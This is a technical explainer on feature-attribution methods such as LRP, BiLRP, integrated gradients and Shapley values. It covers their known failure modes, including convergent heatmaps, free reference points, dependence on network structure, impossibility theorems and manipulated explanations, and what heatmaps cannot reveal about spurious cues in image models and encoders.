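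For example, suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 percent to the second. The second neuron passes on 40 and 60 percent. The table shows how much relevance the first neuron ends up with, depending on where all of it started:

| Layers passed | Started at first neuron | Started at second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
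| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 5 | 57.2% | 57.0% |

After five layers, the choice of starting neuron hardly affects the heatmap. If the two neurons stood for "cat" and "dog", their heatmaps would be nearly identical. Negative shares can prevent this, which is why the basic LRP rule does not have this problem.

Sixt and colleagues compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class on two standard image networks. The structural similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Using the basic rule only in the last layers helped in one network, but even there the later layers could only make whole regions of the heatmap stronger or weaker.

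This failure would be serious for BiLRP, which combines one heatmap per embedding entry. If the rule had converged completely, every entry would have the same heatmap apart from its size. Writing cᵢ for the share of pixel i, BiLRP's formula would reduce to

R_ii′ = c_i · c′_i′ · y

where y is the similarity. Every connection would be the product of two ordinary heatmaps, and the explanation would no longer show which features matched. BiLRP's rule keeps some negative shares, and in the digit test it did match the right digits, so it had not converged there. That doesn't settle the matter for deep encoders. Standard k-means is much less exposed, because its network has only one layer of weights. Moving a centroid changes those weights and therefore the explanation.

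### Objections to the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include several of LRP's inventors, replied to these criticisms in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They agree that explanations should respond to changes in the weights, but argue that a bigger response does not always mean a better explanation.

One reason is that noisy heatmaps score better on SSIM, the usual similarity measure. SSIM is low for two unrelated patterns, so a method that drew a random heatmap each time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives gradient-based methods an unfair advantage.

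Another is that randomising the upper layers leaves part of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and an accurate heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals, so the heatmap should have stayed similar too.

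Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of neurons has activations ten times as large as another group of the same size, and both feed the same neuron through random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's has only about a 3 percent chance of being larger.

They then ran a removal test on 1,000 photographs, replacing patches with blurred ones. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test. They concede that removal tests also create implausible images. They recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail test, not to rank the methods that pass.

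This is a good argument against ranking methods by SSIM, but it does not defend the positive-only rule. Sixt and colleagues used the same trained network when they compared heatmaps for two classes, so noise and leftover activations can't justify nearly identical heatmaps for a cat and a dog in the same picture. The good removal scores don't justify them either, since Eigen-CAM heatmaps can score well without using the class.

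The result also depends on the choice of images. With one object per picture, a trained and a random network may both respond mostly to that object and so produce similar heatmaps. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backprop passed this modified test.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues for another interpretation, that these heatmaps represent the input information a network uses rather than a score for each input. On that reading, a heatmap could still reveal a copyright tag, but it might not show whether the tag counted as evidence for a horse or a car.

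### The free choice of reference points

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) argues that deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind many LRP rules, can justify almost any explanation because it doesn't determine the reference points.

The neuron h₂ in the toy network illustrates the problem. The first two reference points below give the basic and positive-only rules, but any other point where −x₁ + 4x₂ is zero would be just as valid:

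| Reference point (tag, mane) | Relevance of tag | Relevance of mane |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 | 4 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0 | 2 |
| (6, 1.5) | 4 | −2 |

Each of the three rows adds up to 2, and all the expansions are correct. In the last row, the tag's contribution to h₂ is positive even though its weight is negative, because the photo has a smaller tag than the reference.

The freedom increases with several layers. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the reference points stay fixed under small changes in the input, the procedure reduces to a form of gradient times input, so it adds little to that simpler method. If the reference points move with the input, their movement affects the calculation for the layer below. The theory does not limit this movement, so it can change the relevances in any direction.

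They also show that a reference point must lie in the region where the network has the same slopes as at the input. In a small random network, every rule they tested chose some points outside that region, so the expansions at those points describe a different part of the function.

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) calls the reference point a free variable of the method, and suggests that a good one removes the object from the image while leaving the rest unchanged. This advice is sensible but does not determine a single point. By contrast, once the user has decided what an absent feature means, a short list of axioms uniquely determines the Shapley values.

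Deep Taylor decomposition produces candidate rules, so deriving an explanation this way is not evidence that it is faithful. Choosing between the rules requires a separate justification. For k-means with two clusters, one justification for the midpoint rule is that it also gives Shapley values. For deep encoders, the main justification for the choice of γ comes from tests like the one with matching digits.

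### Two networks for one clustering

LRP's result can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes, which Crabbé and van der Schaar list among the method's limitations. Unlike an ordinary neural network, k-means and kernel density estimation have no layers of their own, so whoever neuralizes them has to choose the layers.

Kauffmann and colleagues give two networks for kernel k-means that produce the same output. The naive one subtracts whole distances to clusters, while the improved one compares individual members.

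Suppose each cluster has a single member, at (0, 0) for cluster c and at (0, 2) for its competitor, and the input is (2, 0.2). The squared distance is 4 + 0.04 to c and 4 + 3.24 to the competitor, so the score for c is 3.2. The first feature can't favour either cluster, because it adds 4 to both distances. Dividing each distance by squared differences in the naive network, and using the midpoint as the reference in the improved one, gives:

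| Network and rule | First feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, basic rule | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Naive, positive contributions only | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Improved, either rule | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Under the positive-only rule, the naive network gives more than half the relevance to a feature that makes no difference. The rule keeps the distance to the competitor and drops the distance to c, so the two 4s no longer cancel. The basic rule avoids the error in this example, but if clusters have several members at different distances, the two networks can assign relevance differently even under that rule, because the improved network divides up each comparison separately.

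Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the improved network's first-layer neurons are meaningful because each corresponds to a direction in the input. The example supports them, because anyone can see that the first feature should get nothing, whichever network they prefer. However, their removal test compared the improved network only with methods that ignore network structure, not with the naive network, so it doesn't show how much the choice between the two networks matters on real data.

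A program that runs kernel k-means typically computes similarities to the members of each cluster and then compares the totals. The naive network follows this order more closely, so it would be the better basis for an explanation if a faithful explanation had to follow the program's steps. But the improved network is easier to defend as a description of the boundary between clusters, which is usually what an analyst looking for a spurious strategy wants to know.

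Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid the problem because they depend only on the function, so they give the same answer for both networks. They still need a reference point or a way to hide features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution to papers leaving such choices unstated, including the baseline and how inputs are altered. Papers that explain a neuralized model should also state the form of the network.

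## What can an explanation not reveal about a model's reasons?

An attribution heatmap shows, at best, which features one output depended on. Other evidence is needed to determine what the model represents about those features, why training produced the dependence, and whether the dependence is wrong. For example, when a heatmap highlights the logo on a garbage truck, a viewer may conclude that the encoder can read, that it learned to read from captions, and that it shouldn't be reading, but the heatmap doesn't establish any of these.

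| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Example: printed text in CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Which features did the output depend on? | Attribution, checked by editing the input | Adding a logo made the classifier mistake other vehicles for garbage trucks |
| What does the model represent about them? | Experiments on its internal activations | Certain attention heads carry printed words |
| Why did training produce the dependence? | Retraining with other data or another objective | Captions that repeat the text in images teach a model to read |
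| Is the dependence wrong? | The model's purpose and the conditions of its use | Reading helps to match captions and can mislead a diagnosis |

### What the model represents

A heatmap on a logo could look much the same whether the encoder recognized the word, responded to any lettering, or responded only to sharp edges in a corner. Changing the word while keeping its size and position would help separate these cases. Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Dyslexify* ranked CLIP's attention heads by how much of their attention fell on added text, then made the top heads attend less to the image. For one picture of a firearm with the word "banana" written on it, this lowered the probability of "banana" from 96.8 to 24.6 percent, so the heads carried information about which word was there.

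Reading information out of a model is less reliable than intervening on it. The same researchers trained a linear classifier to tell photographs with added text from the originals. It separated them perfectly, but it classified many originals that contained real text as text-free. The classifier had apparently learned what the added labels looked like, which is itself a spurious strategy. A single head's attention separated the two sets less well, with an AUC of 0.887, but it also rose for real watermarks and copyright tags.

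### Why training produced the dependence

A heatmap describes a finished model, so it can't distinguish between training histories that lead to the same weights. The evidence that captions caused CLIP to learn to read text in images came from training new models on different captions, not from inspecting existing ones.

When two cues appear together, training may favour either one. If every tagged horse also stands in front of a hurdle, for example, two training runs could give equally accurate models, one relying on the tag and the other on the hurdle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of features in order. A heatmap that is accurate for the model from one training run can therefore be misleading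 about the model from the next.

### "Spurious" depends on the use

The BLIP experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how the value of reading depends on the task. These are some of the results for three versions of the model, each trained on three million image-caption pairs and then fine-tuned for the task:

| Training images | Questions about ordinary photos (%) | Questions about text in images (%) | Finding the caption of an ordinary photo (%) | Finding the caption of an image with text (%) |
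|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 71.1 | 15.4 | 65.5 | 72.5 |
| All with text | 68.9 | 19.1 | 58.5 | 81.4 |
| None with text | 71.2 | 13.7 | 66.5 | 48.7 |

Training on images with text improved performance on both reading tasks and worsened it on the other two tasks. No version was best at everything, so which one was flawed depended on the task. Lin and colleagues make a similar point about single images. A name printed on a bag can distract CLIP from the bag, but a brand logo may be the main thing a picture is meant to convey.

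The annotations on chest X-rays can help a model match images to captions but lead to a wrong diagnosis. The encoder, the image and even the heatmap could be identical in both cases. The cases differ in what people want the output for and in whether the cue will still work where they use it.

### Where should developers correct a fault?

If the same feature helps one task and harms another, there is a case for keeping it in a general-purpose encoder and letting each downstream model use or ignore it. In the toy network from the horse example, when both neurons are active, the embedding is h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = −x₁ + 4x₂, where x₁ is the tag and x₂ is the mane. A downstream classifier can compute h₁ + 2h₂ = 9x₂, which depends only on the mane, even though the encoder responds to the tag.

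However, the classifier has to learn that combination, and it won't if the tag predicts the label in its training data. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore argue for correcting the encoder. Otherwise, the developers of every downstream model have to find and correct the same fault. They also point out that a known fault can persist for a long time, because retraining a large encoder is expensive and new releases are infrequent.

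Downstream corrections also have practical problems. One common method retrains a classifier's last layer on a balanced set of examples, which requires knowing which images contain the cue. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the groups to be balanced also shrink quickly as cues are added. Two classes and three cues already make 16 groups, and some may have hardly any images.

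Their alternative, which needs no list of cues, alters images until the classifier's decision changes, and a person or another model judges whether the relevant feature has really changed. The method then trains the classifier on the altered images with corrected labels, so it repairs only one classifier at a time. Delzer and Bender found this the most consistently effective of the correction methods they compared, although Bender had helped to develop it.

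*Dyslexify* offers a compromise by releasing separate versions of CLIP with the text-reading heads switched off, for uses in which misleading text is a greater risk than losing the ability to read. In tests on a CLIP-based model for skin lesions, writing misleading labels on the images lowered accuracy in detecting melanoma by up to 22 points, and switching off the heads recovered up to 19. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose on three of the four datasets. But the method removes text only from the vector that summarises the whole image. Systems such as LLaVA also use the vectors for individual patches, where the text may remain.

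Correcting the encoder is necessary when it has lost information. If the toy encoder returned only h₁, no downstream model could separate the mane from the tag. Kauffmann and colleagues make a similar point about the photographs of anglers. They say that detecting people is useful for many tasks, and that the greater danger is that the encoders suppressed the features of the fish. For cues with legitimate uses, such as text and people, it seems better to strengthen the missing features in the encoder and leave the choice of features to downstream models. Removing a cue from every copy of the encoder makes more sense when hardly anyone needs that cue.

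### Signals that the user does not know about

Many demonstrations of attribution involve a cue that the researchers already suspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user does not suspect the cue. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognize ten breeds of dog. In each task they added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

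To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85 percent of these images moved to the signal's class, and normal if fewer than 10 percent did so for any signal. They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity (SSIM). These are some of the results for bone age:

| Comparison | Integrated gradients, tag | Integrated gradients, blur | Guided Backprop, tag | Guided Backprop, blur |
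|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's heatmap and the signal's true location | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Spurious and normal models, images without the signal | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spurious and normal models, images with the signal | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

In the top row, the heatmaps located the tag fairly well when it was present but failed to locate the blur. The middle row covers the case where an engineer has only images without the signal. For Guided Backprop, the two models' heatmaps were so alike that the engineer would have little reason for concern.

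The two models' explanations were much less alike with integrated gradients, which seems to weaken the conclusion that attribution gives no warning. But an engineer usually has only one model, with no normal version to compare it with. A heatmap also cannot highlight a tag that is absent from the image, however strongly the model relies on such tags.

The heatmaps also gave false alarms. For dogs, plain gradient heatmaps from normal models on tagged images had a similarity of 0.76 to an ideal map showing only the tag, compared with 0.71 for the spurious models. SSIM, the similarity measure, probably exaggerates the match because two mostly blank images look alike, but an engineer could not have used these heatmaps to tell which model to reject.

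Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants about possible spurious signals and did not warn the others. The table gives median answers:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
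| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad, a gradient heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which scores named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who received no warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the rating of the spurious model from 4 to 3. The explanations raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and the training examples lowered the rating of the normal model just as much. Only warned participants using TCAV clearly rejected the spurious model, and TCAV requires someone to name the suspicious concept first. About a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with the field, so specialists might do better.

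*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals. In one practical counterexample, spectral relevance analysis revealed the blue strips around the aeroplanes after its developers had overlooked them. However, the images they studied contained the strips, and the researchers looked at groups of heatmaps instead of single ones.

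The study covers only image classifiers, but choosing the right images is also difficult when explaining encoders. BiLRP revealed that PubMedCLIP uses annotations when it was applied to pairs in which both X-rays had them, and it could not have revealed this from a pair without any.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. Its theorems cover methods such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, which satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. This linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

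Suppose a user wants to know whether a slightly stronger tag would change the output. A model with the tag as its only feature is enough to show the problem. The tag's strength is 1 and the reference is 0, so completeness forces the attribution to be the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Here are four possible models, each of which follows one straight line from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 upwards:

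| Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Attribution of the tag | Effect of a slightly stronger tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | Output rises |

Three of the models have the same attribution but respond differently, and the one with an attribution of zero is among the most sensitive. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any attribution and any local behaviour, some model has both, provided the model type is flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. A user who sees only the attribution therefore can't be sure of predicting that behaviour better than by random guessing.

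The attributions in the table aren't wrong, but they measure a different effect. Each one equals the drop in the model's output when the tag is removed altogether. This is closer to what researchers did when they erased the tag from the horse photographs. But when features interact, the attribution can differ from this drop. In the toy horse network, the tag's Shapley value is 11, while removing the tag lowers the output by 10.

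A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often real models behave this way, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict which features, when changed by up to 10 percent of their range, would noticeably alter the output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image test treated every pixel as a separate feature, and a single pixel rarely affects the output much, so the test shows little about whether a heatmap can locate a tag made up of hundreds of pixels.

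The theorems do not rule out using gradients to predict the effect of very small changes, or using attributions on linear models. They also allow testing a feature directly by changing it many times and watching the output. If a tenth of the possible changes would reveal an effect, 22 random tries have a 90 percent chance of finding it. The number of tries needed rises steeply with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 tries may be needed in a difficult case.

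The argument doesn't require classes, so it also applies to deep encoders. If the output in the table were an embedding with a single entry, the first three models would each have an embedding of 1. The dot product of the embedding with that fixed value would be the same function as before, and label-free importance would be 1 for all three models. The argument may not apply to simpler unsupervised models. With two clusters, the k-means score is linear, so the attribution and the weights give its behaviour exactly. With more clusters, the score is the smallest of several linear functions, which is not flexible enough for the general proof to apply directly.

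### Signals without a location

The blurred backgrounds were hard to detect partly because a heatmap can only assign relevance to places. Bender and colleagues list other things attribution can miss, including a model's sensitivity to an image's colours, scale or position. They add that it can't highlight an absent feature. This isn't true for every model, since cluster explanations highlighted the empty areas that distinguish a 3 from an 8. But when the missing feature has no fixed place, there may be nothing to highlight.

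Heatmaps would be especially misleading for a model that used only overall brightness. Suppose one hospital's scanner produces brighter X-rays, and a model scores each X-ray by its average pixel value. Gradient times input, basic LRP and integrated gradients from a black reference would all give each pixel relevance in proportion to its brightness. The heatmap would be a copy of the X-ray, with the bones highlighted most. A radiologist could easily conclude that the model relied on the bones.

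Frequency explanations help with blur and fine noise, but much less with a colour cast. A more direct test is to change the brightness, tint or scale of the whole image and measure how the output responds. Somebody has to think of the right change, though counterfactual images can sometimes suggest it. When Bender and colleagues altered pictures of blond women to change a hair-colour classifier's decision, some of the altered pictures showed blond men, which revealed that the classifier used gender as a cue for hair colour.

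### Why a clean heatmap is weak evidence

A heatmap can also change when the model's output barely changes. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to images that kept the network's output almost constant but could give the explanation almost any form. In one case, they turned the heatmap into a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

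They trace this to the geometry of the network's function. For example, suppose the output is the larger of two features, x₁ and x₂. Gradient times input gives all the relevance to the first feature at (1.01, 1) and all of it to the second at (1, 1.01). The two inputs are almost identical and have the same output, but they lie on either side of a sharp bend in the function.

Replacing the maximum with a smooth version would divide the relevance almost equally at both points. Neuralized clusterings also divide relevance softly among competing clusters, so if two competitors are almost tied, a tiny change in the input doesn't move all the relevance from one to the other unless the stiffness is very high.

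Developers can also produce misleading heatmaps without meaning to. Some train a model to put its relevance where a person thinks it belongs, hoping the model will then use those features. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on pictures of clothing placed over photographic backgrounds. They added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that matched the class, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcuts no longer predicted the class in the test images.

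Training the heatmaps directly raised the share of relevance on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with everything except the clothing masked raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the heatmaps less. Masking worked best for the squares and some of the backgrounds, and less well for the tint, which also covered the clothing.

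In the setting where the coloured square predicted the class most strongly, a combination of these methods improved accuracy and made the heatmaps more plausible, but the heatmaps became less faithful in a test that altered the highest-ranked features. Dembinsky and colleagues think that the heatmaps shifted towards the clothing more than the model did. An implausible heatmap can be more informative than a plausible one, since an accurate heatmap would have highlighted the square before the correction.

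The improvements were greatest for gradient-based heatmaps, the kind used in training, and smaller for methods that hide parts of the image. An auditor should therefore prefer a method that the developers did not use in training.

A clean heatmap may be weak evidence that a model is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 percent of models have a spurious strategy, and that 90 percent of sound models and 60 percent of flawed ones produce clean heatmaps. A clean heatmap then lowers the probability of a flaw only from 30 to 22 percent. More heatmaps of the same kind may add little, because none of them will reveal a cue that is missing from the test images or spread evenly over them.
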